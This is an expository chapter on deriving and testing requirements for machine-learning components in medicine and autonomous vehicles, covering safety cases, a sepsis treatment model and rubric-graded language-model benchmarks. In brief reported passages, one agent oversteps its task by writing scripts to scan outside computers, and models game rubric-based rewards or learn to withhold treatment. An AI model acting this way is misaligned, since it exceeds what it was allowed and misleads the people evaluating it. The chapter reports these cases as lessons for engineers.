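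Higher accuracy did not mean better compliance with the rule. Random forests broke it least often but had the lowest area under the curve at five years, so a hospital choosing by that measure would have ranked the most compliant method last. The area under the curve cannot reveal breaches of the rule because it compares different patients at one horizon, while the rule concerns one patient's predictions at different horizons.

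The experiment counted any fall, however small, so the 99 percent does not measure how misleading the predictions were. In an earlier version of the paper, Giunchiglia and colleagues conceded that the direct impact in this example was probably limited. Still, a doctor would struggle to explain to a patient why their seven-year risk was lower than their six-year risk. The rule is also easy to check because it needs no labels. A hospital can apply it to every prediction in use without waiting ten years to see who develops diabetes. However, a model can satisfy the rule without being accurate, for example by predicting a 5 percent risk for everyone at every horizon.

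Giunchiglia and colleagues describe a similar result for driving. Six models labelled road users and traffic lights in 22 videos, choosing from 41 labels. Researchers had written 243 logical rules about which combinations of labels were possible, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. At least 89 percent of predictions broke one or more rules, whatever threshold the researchers set for assigning a label. Some training labels also broke the rules, for example by marking a vehicle as both incoming and outgoing, so the rules can also help check annotations. A later section covers models that obey such rules by construction.

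### When requirements conflict

Each of these requirements may be reasonable and the set still impossible to meet. The clearest case is fairness between groups with different base rates, meaning that the condition is more common in one than in the other. If *p* is the base rate and PPV the positive predictive value, then

false-alarm rate = sensitivity × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Here the false-alarm rate is 1 minus specificity. If two groups have the same sensitivity and PPV but different values of *p*, their false-alarm rates must differ, unless the model never gives a false alarm or never finds a case. Suppose 5 percent of group A and 2 percent of group B develop sepsis, and the alert has a sensitivity of 80 percent in both.

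| What the hospital makes equal, besides sensitivity | False-alarm rate, A and B | PPV, A and B | Share of patients flagged, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate ("equalised odds") | 10% and 10% | 30% and 14% | 13.5% and 11.4% |
| PPV | 10% and 3.9% | 30% and 30% | 13.5% and 5.4% |
| Share flagged ("demographic parity") | 10% and 12.1% | 30% and 12% | 13.5% and 13.5% |

Better data or a better algorithm can reduce the errors, but an imperfect model cannot satisfy all three rows. The hospital has to decide which inequality does the least harm. For a sepsis alert that only prompts a nurse to look at the patient, the first row is probably the best choice because it gives patients in both groups the same chance of a missed case and of an unnecessary check. If an alert started a risky treatment, the low PPV in group B would matter more.

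Accuracy can also conflict with robustness. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) studied patterns that help a model predict the label, but that people cannot interpret and that tiny deliberate changes can disrupt. Models trained only on such patterns performed well above chance on five medical image tasks. Models trained to resist small changes were less accurate on ordinary test images but did markedly better on images with controlled shifts. A clinic with one well-maintained camera might reasonably prefer higher accuracy on ordinary images, while a screening programme with many old cameras would need a model that handles shifts well.

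Some apparent conflicts between requirements are not real. Cui and colleagues compared ways of adapting models that outline structures in medical images. Updating all the weights gave the highest accuracy on clean images and the smallest average drop in accuracy on altered ones. The drop was nearly twice as large with LoRA, which uses fewer resources because it trains only a small number of added weights. The trade-off was between robustness and training resources, so a team should find out what it would be giving up before it relaxes a requirement.

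### How teams record the choice

Habibullah proposes five steps: select and rank the kinds of requirement, define each kind and the part of the system it covers, settle the trade-offs, choose the measures, and fill in a template for each individual requirement. The framework addresses real problems, as practitioners had complained of missing baselines and poor documentation. The only evidence for it is interviews with five practitioners, and a requirement written with the template may still be untestable. One of Habibullah's examples of a specific requirement, "The lane identification model must have an accuracy of 99.99%", gives no population, conditions or confidence level.

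Bajraktari, Krause and Kücherer developed a similar template in *Documentation of Non-Functional Requirements for Systems with Machine Learning Components*. They worked with adesso, a German IT company where staff reported inconsistent formats and missing information that caused trouble during implementation. The template's most useful field is a list of acceptance criteria. In their example, the criteria define "high-quality" training data for predicting vehicle maintenance as having no duplicates, two classes that differ in size by at most 15 percent, and 95 percent correct labels in a manual check of at least 10 percent of the data.

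Applied to the fairness decision above, the template could look like this:

| Field | Entry for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Goal | The alert detects sepsis equally well in groups A and B |
| Acceptance criteria | In each group, sensitivity is at least 80 percent and the false-alarm rate at most 10 percent; the 95 percent confidence limits are no worse than 75 and 12 percent |
| Class | Fairness |
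| Object | ML model |
| Priority | Must have |
| Justification | A missed case does more harm than an unnecessary check |
| Other notes | PPV will be about 30 percent in A and 14 percent in B; clinicians and patient representatives accepted this difference |
| Owner | Lead data scientist |

The nine classes the template suggests do not include fairness, although teams can add their own. The template also has no field for the alternative the team rejected or for the people who approved the decision, so both have to go under the optional "other notes". These records should be compulsory for a safety-relevant component, because if the base rates change, the hospital will need to know which inequality it accepted and whom to ask about it.

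Project managers and developers at a second company tried the template on three projects and found that it improved communication and helped them set priorities. They considered it unnecessary during a proof of concept. Skipping it then may suit ordinary software, but a medical team often chooses its patient groups and collects its data in that phase. If the team specifies a minimum sensitivity for each group only later, it may have too few cases to test whether the model meets that requirement.

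## How are safety requirements derived from clinical hazards?

Safety engineers start from the harm and work backwards, whereas the behavioural requirements in the last section came mostly from weighing one kind of error against another. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as untreated low blood pressure. Engineers derive a safety requirement from a hazard to make the harm less likely. If a hospital requires a sensitivity of 80 percent for safety reasons, it should be able to say which hazard this requirement controls and why 80 percent is enough.

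Engineers present this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) traces the practice to the nuclear industry, from which it spread to petrochemical plants, railways and the military. A manufacturer has to show that it has understood the risks and dealt with them, not only that it followed a technical standard. Developers and regulators usually negotiate what counts as "acceptably safe", so Sujan and colleagues suggest the more modest aim of making the system's risks explicit.

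### The six stages of AMLAS

Safety engineers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building such a case for an ML component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set it out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) reviewed it for use in healthcare, and the English National Health Service has published supplementary guidance on it. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its six stages with a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car.

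In stage 1, engineers take the hazards of the whole system and decide what the component must do to control them, without yet mentioning machine learning. The hazard here is that the car drives through a stop sign and hits someone. Comparing the car with a careful human driver gives a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, and dividing that by the number of signs on such a journey gives a tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The camera takes many frames of each sign, so the car has several chances to recognise it, and the car's speed and brakes determine how early it must do so. Paterson and colleagues therefore require the detector to identify a stop sign correctly in 95 percent of frames in which one is within 80 metres. Braking for a sign that isn't there is also hazardous, because the car behind may not stop in time, so they limit false detections to less than 1 percent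 of frames.

A reader cannot recompute the 95 percent because the intermediate figures are not given. The step from signs to frames also depends on the domain assumption that misses are spread out across signs. Without it, a detector could meet the requirement and still fail on every frame of 5 percent of stop signs, perhaps because those signs are dirty.

The performance required of a component depends partly on the people who work with it. For a cancer-screening model, Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to record how closely an independent clinician checks the output. The model's requirements can be less strict if the clinician checks carefully, but engineers also have to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

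Stage 2 turns these requirements into measures of the model's performance and robustness. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly want from a component and what they manage to write down. In the stop-sign example, the requirement becomes a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated levels of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. Mean average precision is a single score that reflects missed signs, false detections and position errors. Using it alone is risky because more accurate box placement could offset missed signs in the score, and the 2021 guidance warns against relying on one measure. Paterson and colleagues accept that developers must show separately that a model with this score meets the original requirements.

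Stage 3 derives data requirements from the safety requirements. If the component has to work in heavy rain, the data must include heavy rain. The developers in the example add synthetic images because they have too few real ones. They also set aside verification data that the people training the model never see. In stage 4, developers train candidate models and log their decisions. Several candidates may pass, and to choose between one that misses fewer signs and one that falsely detects fewer, developers have to consider how each error affects the car.

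In stage 5, testers who had no part in development test the chosen model on the verification data, which should over-represent difficult but realistic cases. In stage 6, engineers install the model and repeat the tests on the car's own computer, since compressing the model to fit may reduce its performance. They also record the assumptions that someone has to keep checking once the car is on the road.

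At each stage, engineers produce part of the safety case by filling in a template that breaks a claim into smaller claims until each rests on a document or test result. The top claim is that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. It comes with an assumption, labelled A1.1, that the analysis of the whole system identified those requirements correctly. In Zave and Jackson's terms, engineers using AMLAS argue that the component meets the specification S, but assume that S is the right specification for securing the requirements R.

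### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical application of AMLAS is to the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm searches for the decisions that earn the highest total reward. It learned from records of what doctors had done, with a positive reward if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and a negative one if not.

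That reward contains no information about which doses are dangerous. Sujan and colleagues mention the risk that a model might learn not to treat the patients most likely to die, because unsuccessful treatment would not improve its reward.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, set out to add the missing safety requirements. Doctors have no consensus on the right treatment for sepsis, and no simulator is good enough to explore the limits of treatment without putting patients at risk. Expert clinicians therefore used the literature and their own judgement to define four hazardous scenarios, in which a patient receives too little or too much of one of the two drugs. In the table, MAP is mean arterial pressure and CVP is central venous pressure, a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation, both in millimetres of mercury.

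| Scenario | Patient's state | Unsafe decision | Times patients were in this state | Times clinicians made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP at most 55 and CVP at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
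| D | MAP at least 75, CVP at least 15 and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose (over 240 mL per hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The harms are organ failure and death from untreated low blood pressure in A and C, bleeding and stroke from excessive pressure in B, and organ failure from accumulated fluid in D. The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays, and contained 984,269 decision points.

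Festor and colleagues first checked the original model against the scenarios. In A, B and D, it made significantly fewer unsafe recommendations than the clinicians had, while the difference in C could have been due to chance. They then subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a decision matched a scenario, and retrained the model. They found by trial and error that a 30-point penalty was needed to change the recommendations.

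| Who decided | Unsafe decisions | Share of all decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained model made 12 percent fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians, but the penalty removed only 1,150 of the original model's 20,079 unsafe decisions, or about 6 percent. A penalty lowers the expected reward of an unsafe decision without forbidding it, so the model can still choose it if the expected reward remains high enough. A later section covers hard constraints, which rule a decision out altogether. The retrained model would meet the requirement "fewer unsafe decisions than clinicians" but not "no patient with a MAP below 55 goes untreated", and a hospital would have to decide which of these it meant.

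The retrained model also recommended more low doses of vasopressors. Festor and colleagues suggest these doses may have been corrections for low blood pressure that clinicians had left untreated. But scenario A no longer applies once the patient gets any vasopressor, so the count does not measure whether the dose was large enough to help.

The limits are expert judgements. No clear threshold defines low blood pressure, and CVP is a poor measure of fluid volume. Some of the decisions counted as unsafe were probably right. Doctors may deliberately raise the blood pressure of a patient whose brain arteries have narrowed after a haemorrhage, and the data still included some dying patients from whom doctors were withholding treatment. In scenario A, clinicians more often left the pressure low in patients who were otherwise less ill, perhaps on purpose. The 21,489 decisions therefore can't be treated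 as a count of mistakes, and the model's advantage may be partly due to doctors having information that is missing from the records. Enforcing the four limits without exception could harm patients who need treatment outside them.

All of the testing was retrospective. The researchers compared the model's recommendations with old records, and no patient was treated on its advice. They estimated that the original model would earn a reward of 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the clinicians 0, and concluded that safety need not reduce performance much. The evidence for that is thin, because the models' estimates rely on the outcomes of clinicians' decisions, and because the retrained model's score includes the new penalties and so isn't directly comparable. The study also left out AMLAS's data management and deployment stages, so it provides only part of the evidence needed for a safety case.

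### Work since the AI Clinician study

The York group now holds that the original AMLAS does not directly apply to reinforcement learning, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it. Because the danger often comes from a sequence of actions rather than a single output, the component's safety requirements are largely the same as the system's. The paper also describes an alternative to a fixed penalty, in which the algorithm tracks safety penalties separately, adjusts their weight during training and tries to keep the expected total below a limit. Developers can state this limit in advance, but it applies to an average and not to each decision. The paper demonstrates the adapted method on a simulated delivery vehicle, so nobody has yet shown that it works for a treatment like sepsis care.

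Other researchers have studied the doctor, whom many hazard analyses treat as the safeguard. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians assessed six simulated sepsis patients and received safe or unsafe advice on doses. Doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93 percent of the researchers' safe and unsafe ratings, which suggests that experts can recognise clear cases even though they have no agreed threshold. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* also tests whether another person can talk clinicians out of their initial decision.

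The most informative results come from *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. The system's recommendations improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but were significantly worse in complex cases. A safety requirement on the total number of unsafe decisions, like the total in the AI Clinician study, could easily hide this pattern. The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex decisions. Those who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3 percent of the time, whereas always following the advice would have led them to choose it 31.8 percent of the time. The physicians corrected much of the bad advice, but a hazard analysis that assumes they correct all of it would be wrong.

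### Physiological and numerical requirements

Two other applications show more directly how a hazard leads to a numerical requirement. An artificial pancreas measures the glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes, predicts how it will change and gives insulin. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2023) derive requirements for the prediction component from what is known about the body. In *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2023) published the complete safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator.

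| Step | Artificial pancreas | SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Glucose falls below 70 or rises above 180 mg/dL | The car does not brake for a pedestrian |
| System requirement | Calculate the insulin dose accurately | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Component requirement | Predicted glucose changes no faster than the body allows | Identify the pedestrian when radar gives less than 4 seconds to collision |
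| Number | At most 40 mg/dL between predictions five minutes apart | 93 percent accuracy within 80 metres |
| Where the number came from | Earlier research on glucose models | An example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked in tests |

For the artificial pancreas, Bagheri and colleagues trained a small neural network on data from 20 simulated patients, after excluding ten others whose simulated glucose fell below zero. The network used an hour of glucose, insulin and meal data to predict glucose over the next 30 minutes. Its typical error was 3.03 mg/dL, well below the limit of 12 mg/dL they took from the literature. They then checked the physiological requirements with formal verification, which searches a given range of inputs for any that would violate a requirement. With the original ranges and thresholds, the network violated every requirement they checked.

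One likely reason is that only 0.25 percent of the data showed glucose that was too low or too high. The average error mainly measures how well the network predicts when the patient is in no danger, so it is weak evidence about the hazard.

Bagheri and colleagues then narrowed the input ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some of the requirements held. For example, the network met a stricter limit of 20 mg/dL per five minutes when all its glucose readings were between 109 and 180 mg/dL, but that range excludes low glucose, which is half of the hazard. A larger network fixed some of the smaller one's violations but introduced another, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the proof for each new version. A doctor can judge whether requirements derived from physiology are true, but this advantage is lost once a team adjusts them to suit the model, because they then describe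 the model's behavior rather than the patient's physiology.

SMIRK's requirements are easier to test but harder to justify. The 80-metre range is well founded, because the car covers about 78 metres in 4 seconds at its top speed of 70 km/h. But Borg and colleagues took the 93 percent figure from an illustration in the AMLAS guidance and then confirmed that their system could reach it. This shows that the figure is achievable, but not that missing up to 7 percent of pedestrians is acceptable.

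The safety case covers a second hazard, "ghost braking", in which the car brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian. On the verification data, the detector alone gave false positives in 0.21 percent of images, more than the permitted 0.1 percent. Borg and colleagues therefore added a second model that rejects images unlike those in training, which reduced false positives to 0.015 percent. But it also rejected real pedestrians, which raised the share of misses within 50 metres from 0.18 to 3.2 percent. The system still met the 7 percent limit on misses, even though protecting against ghost braking had made them almost eighteen times as frequent.

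Another requirement limits clustered misses by allowing the component to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1 percent of five-image sequences. The published results use a limit of 3 percent instead. The complete component reached 2.3 percent, which is within that limit but violates the requirement. Outsiders can notice this discrepancy only because Borg and colleagues published the whole argument, which few manufacturers do.

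### Do the component requirements add up to a safe system?

Borg and colleagues also used SMIRK to directly test the assumption that AMLAS leaves to others. They ran the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. It recognised the pedestrian in the first possible frame and began to brake every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which had barely slowed down at impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before impact.

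Better detection could not have prevented these collisions. Even the system requirement was met, since it covers only whether the car starts braking, not whether it stops in time. Stakeholders want the car not to hit people, so the specification would also need a limit on speed or a way to detect people earlier.

The 25 scenarios are also better evidence about this particular detector than about its requirements, because it performed much better in them than the 93 percent it had to achieve. To find out whether 93 percent is enough, engineers would have to simulate a detector that only just meets its requirements, with the misses placed where they do the most damage. Hawkins and colleagues list this general kind of simulation among the ways to validate requirements in stage 2. A hospital could check the requirements for a sepsis alert in a similar way, by assuming that the 20 percent of cases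 it is allowed to miss are the sickest patients and asking clinicians what would happen to them.

The gap can be wider when people act on the output. Call handlers at ambulance services fail to recognise about a quarter of cardiac arrests. Sujan and colleagues describe a Danish trial in which an AI system recognised them better than the call handlers did, but call handlers who had its help did not improve significantly. The call handlers may have lost confidence in the system because of frequent false alarms, or they may already have been close to the best achievable rate. In either case, the system would have met a requirement on its recognition rate with little benefit to patients.

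Bagheri and colleagues try to close the gap by dividing the argument into two parts. They argue first that the insulin controller is safe if the glucose predictions are accurate, and then that the predictions are accurate. The argument is sound only if "accurate" means the same thing in both parts. A controller that has to react to falling glucose needs predictions that are reliable while glucose is falling, and a low average error does not guarantee this.

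York addresses this with SACE, a separate method for the whole system. SACE sits above AMLAS, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation in *aaip launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*. Paterson and colleagues agree that AMLAS needs to be used with such a method. Dividing the work this way is reasonable for a carmaker, which controls the whole vehicle, but they point out that in healthcare people rarely define the boundaries between systems, services and care pathways. A hospital that buys a model with an AMLAS safety case should therefore ask who has argued for assumption A1.1. If nobody has, the hospital has evidence that the model does what the supplier promised, but no argument that this keeps its patients safe.

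### Can a list of hazards be complete?

Even soundly derived requirements protect only against the hazards that were listed. Festor and colleagues sensibly covered four scenarios, too much and too little of each of two drugs, but left out treatment that comes too late. They name further hazards, such as giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. A model could therefore avoid all four scenarios and still be dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge more generally that it is very hard to write even a credible set of requirements for an open environment, let alone a complete one.

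Defenders of the method reply that it is iterative. A failed test or a new finding at any stage sends engineers back to earlier stages, and Festor and colleagues expect later versions to include more scenarios, each with its own penalty. This is a better answer than claiming completeness, and it has worked at least once. Paterson and colleagues report that a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, already in clinical trials and use, revealed hazards its designers had not identified. In one case, the model correctly reported cancer, which a test of sensitivity would have counted as a success, but marked too little of the affected tissue on its map. The team went back to its hazard analysis.

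The same example shows the drawback of relying on iteration, since the new hazards became apparent only once the tool was in use. This is more acceptable when an unlisted hazard can do little harm before someone notices it. A pathologist who looks at the tissue may notice that the map is incomplete, but an artificial pancreas can give a wrong dose while its user is asleep, so its makers need to do far more of their search for hazards before release.

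Someone must also have a duty to start each iteration. Regulators impose some such duties, and runtime monitors can help detect unexpected behaviour; later sections cover both. The hospital can also write a condition into the contract: "The supplier states how it searched for hazards and which kinds it did not consider. The supplier revises the list of hazards, and every requirement that depends on it, within 30 days of any incident that fits no listed hazard." The list may still be incomplete, but clinicians can use the supplier's statement to decide where to look for missing hazards.

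## How are requirements stated when the component is a general-purpose language model?

The developers of the sepsis alert and the retinopathy systems chose the training data, and each model had one task. A hospital or vendor may instead build on a general-purpose language model, which a supplier has trained on vast amounts of text to give written answers to almost any request. The hospital doesn't know what the training data contain, so it cannot require them to cover its patients or equipment. Two correct free-text answers can have almost no words in common. The supplier can also replace the model after the hospital has tested it.

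Requirements that come from the surrounding system, such as limits on response time, still apply to a general-purpose language model. Lewis and colleagues point out that engineers derive them for pre-trained models too. The practitioners in their survey thought that 70 percent of the properties they named needed testing in both language models and traditional models. They considered some properties more relevant to language models, including controllability and confabulation (the invention of facts).

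The hospital first has to narrow the task, because "read eye reports" is too broad to specify or test. *Large language models for ophthalmic examination understanding* (Wang, Lin and Yang, 2026) reviews 37 studies of general-purpose models applied to eye examinations. The models were fairly reliable at extracting standard measurements, but less so at interpreting images or recommending treatment. In one study, ChatGPT extracted all the summary figures from 60 visual field reports but made mistakes in locating the defects. In another, it chose an appropriate type of artificial lens for 37.8 percent of 146 eyes, compared with 72.1 percent for surgeons.

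### Instructions to the model

The most direct way to state a requirement is to write it in the prompt, the instructions that the developer gives the model with each request. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to requirements that a prompt leaves out. For each of three tasks, such as giving travel advice, they collected 20 plausible requirements, wrote prompts that each contained ten of them, and checked the outputs against all 20.

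In 41.1 percent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. That share fell to 22.9 percent for requirements that apply only under some condition, such as warning travellers about bad weather. Many clinical requirements are also conditional, for example "if the patient could not keep still, mark the measurement as unreliable".

Models also met unstated requirements less consistently from one version to the next. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20 percent on 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48 percent less likely to be easy to skim.

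Developers could not solve this by putting every requirement in the prompt. Models met a requirement that stood alone in the prompt 98.7 percent of the time on average, but with 19 requirements in one prompt, GPT-4o's average was 85.0 percent. On two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, accuracy fell from 95.0 to 78.5 percent. Suppliers have since replaced all these models, and newer ones may well follow long prompts better. But the study also suggests that the prompt and the list of requirements should be separate documents, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the percentages. Yang and colleagues improved results by leaving out of the prompt some requirements that the model met anyway, but a hospital can do this safely only if it still tests for those requirements.

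Developers often discover missing requirements by reading outputs, which can take a long time. Suppose a requirement is relevant to a share *r* of inputs, the model violates it in a share *v* of those, and the reader notices a share *q* of the violations. To have a 95 percent chance of discovering it, the developer has to read about

*N* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r* × *v* × *q*)

outputs. If one eye report in 50 lists the left eye first, and the model then swaps the eyes one time in ten, even a developer who notices every swap has to read about 1,500 reports.

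### From a stated need to a pass mark

Suppose a glaucoma clinic receives reports from many opticians, and its staff retype the eye pressures into the patients' records. High pressure can damage the optic nerve, so a wrong value could delay treatment. The clinic wants a language model to extract the pressures.

| Step | Entry for the glaucoma clinic |
|---|---|
| Stated need | Doctors see the current pressure in each eye without anyone retyping it |
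| Instruction in the prompt | Extract the pressure for each eye. If the report gives none, write "not stated". Never estimate |
| Output format | For each eye: pressure, unit, date, and the words in the report that contain the value |
| Automatic checks | The unit is mmHg, the pressure is between 3 and 70, the date is not in the future, and the quoted words occur in the report |
| Rubric items for one test report | "The right eye's pressure is 28 mmHg." "The left eye's pressure is 14 mmHg." "The output does not present last year's pressure as current." |
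| Pass mark | The rate of reports with a wrong or invented pressure is below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The model extracts at least 95 percent of the pressures that the reports contain |

The format and checks follow Wang and colleagues, who recommend predefined fields, explicit handling of missing values, and automatic checks for implausible values, wrong units and confusion between left and right. Ordinary code can run these checks on every report in daily use. A record that swaps 28 and 14 would still pass, because both values are plausible and both occur in the report. The rubric items catch the swap during testing because a clinician has already read the report and recorded the correct answer.

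*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), which tests models that assist doctors with patient records, gives rules for writing the items used to grade a model's response. A grader must be able to answer each item with yes or no, and the item should contain the actual value, so "mentions the pressure" is not enough. For safety-critical decisions, one item should check that the model does not make a dangerous recommendation.

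With 500 test reports, the first part of the pass mark allows one report with a wrong or invented pressure. The second part keeps a model from passing by answering "not stated" every time. Code can compare the extracted numbers with the clinicians' answers, but if the clinic also wants a written summary of what has changed since the last visit, a person or another model has to grade it. The clinic should therefore put as much of the output as possible into fields.

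### Evaluation suites with physicians' rubrics

To state requirements for free-text output, developers use an evaluation suite, which is a set of test cases with a rubric for each. Alenezi describes how teams that build on language models increasingly encode their requirements directly in such a suite, which they can run throughout the system's life. A suite also partly addresses Kästner's concern that stakeholders cannot read a neural network's weights, because a stakeholder such as a doctor can read a rubric item and object to it.

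The best-known example in medicine is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 rubric criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. A language model grades the responses. HealthBench is now of little use for choosing between models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 models, ran it on eight of them and dropped it because their scores were so close together.

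They kept four other public suites, including two built around clinicians' requests. HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations with clinicians. *PhysicianBench* (2026) has 100 tasks based on real requests from primary care doctors to specialists, which the model must complete in a simulated records system. The table shows results from November 2026 for five leading models.

| Model | Clinical decision-making (HealthBench Professional, 0–100) | Safety and ethics (HealthBench Professional, 0–100) | PhysicianBench tasks completed |
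|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 57.5 | 48.4 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 59.5 | 58.9 | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 52.8 | 51.0 | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 51.2 | 21.0 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 63.6 | 62.5 | 46% |

GPT-6 Astra gave the best answers of the five models but completed the fewest tasks, so a hospital that chose a model using only one suite could end up with one that does worse at the other kind of work. GPT-5.4, also an OpenAI model, graded the HealthBench Professional answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a grader may overlook errors that models of its own family tend to make, so the choice of grader may explain part of GPT-6 Astra's lead.

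The scoring rule matters as much as the test cases. A PhysicianBench task counts as completed only if the model passes every checkpoint in it. The ten highest-ranked models in *InclusionMed* passed 86 percent of checkpoints but completed about 50 percent of the tasks. A supplier could truthfully report either figure, so the specification has to state which one the pass mark applies to.

### Errors that rubrics miss

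A rubric covers only what its writers thought of. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by inserting one clinical error into each of a set of answers to questions from HealthBench and two other suites. Twelve clinical reviewers looked at a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80 percent of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then graded both versions with the suite's own rubric.

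The most common result was a tie. Counting ties as half, the original answer beat the altered one in 59.9 percent of HealthBench pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven, the result was close to guessing. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although the clinicians agreed these were serious. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no visible difference to the score.

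These results show that a high rubric score is poor evidence that an answer contains no dangerous error. They do not measure how often models make such errors, because the researchers inserted them on purpose. Checking each claim against search results caught roughly three-quarters of the errors in a set of pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. But the same check also flagged claims in 55 percent of the original answers, and nobody verified how many of those claims were wrong.

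*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) examines the rubrics themselves. For 89 percent of the HealthBench Professional conversations, a majority of five models judged that the rubric lacked a criterion the question implied, though individual models differed widely in the flaws they found. Some criteria also give full credit for "at least one of the following". When the researchers split these into separate items, scores on the affected conversations fell by as much as 15.9 points. The ranking of six models stayed the same, but a pass mark is an absolute score, so a hospital's decision could depend on the wording of the items.

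### Errors by graders, and tuning to the test

Automatic graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, graders scored between 0.80 and 0.85 against physicians' agreed answers, where 1 is perfect, while agreement between individual physicians was 0.76. But matching physicians is a low standard, since *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases overall and in 25.8 percent of cases about emergency referrals. If two physicians cannot agree whether an answer meets a requirement, the requirement is unclear, and the team should rewrite it before looking for a better grader.

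Graders also differ in strictness. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on a set of clinical language models, graded another model on HealthBench with a different grader from OpenAI's. The model scored 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had published, and 11.6 points higher on the hardest questions. A pass mark of 60 therefore means little unless the specification also fixes the grader, its version and its instructions.

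Developers can also tune a model to the test by using rubric scores as the reward in training. Farrow and colleagues cite work in which this raised HealthBench scores and a study in which it made answers more complete but less factual. A public test suite may also end up in a model's training data. The clinic's 500 reports are private, which protects against both problems, but if the clinic's developers keep adjusting the prompt until the model passes the test, they are tuning to it too. They need a second set of reports that they use only for the final decision.

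These objections are much weaker for the glaucoma clinic than for a system that gives open-ended advice. The clinic can list nearly everything that makes an extracted pressure right or wrong, and check it with code. Nobody can list in advance every dangerous sentence an advice system might produce, so clinicians still have to review a sample of its real answers, although a suite helps find faults and compare versions.

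### Requirements for agents

An agent needs requirements on what it does as well as on what it writes. In the October 2026 interview study by Cannavale and colleagues, requirements on what an agent does included which tools it may use and what it may decide by itself. Participants disagreed about whether writing the prompt was a requirements decision or a technical one, and the prompt was often the main requirements document. Given the results of Yang and colleagues, relying on the prompt this way is risky because it leaves no separate list of requirements to test against.

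Failures often revealed requirements that nobody had written down. One team had told an agent to act as an "analyst" of log files, and it began writing scripts to scan computers outside the organisation. A participant proposed rewriting the agent's prompt. Another team found that its agent was overconfident, added a requirement against unfounded confidence, and delayed the release. Teams turned such failures into test criteria for the next version.

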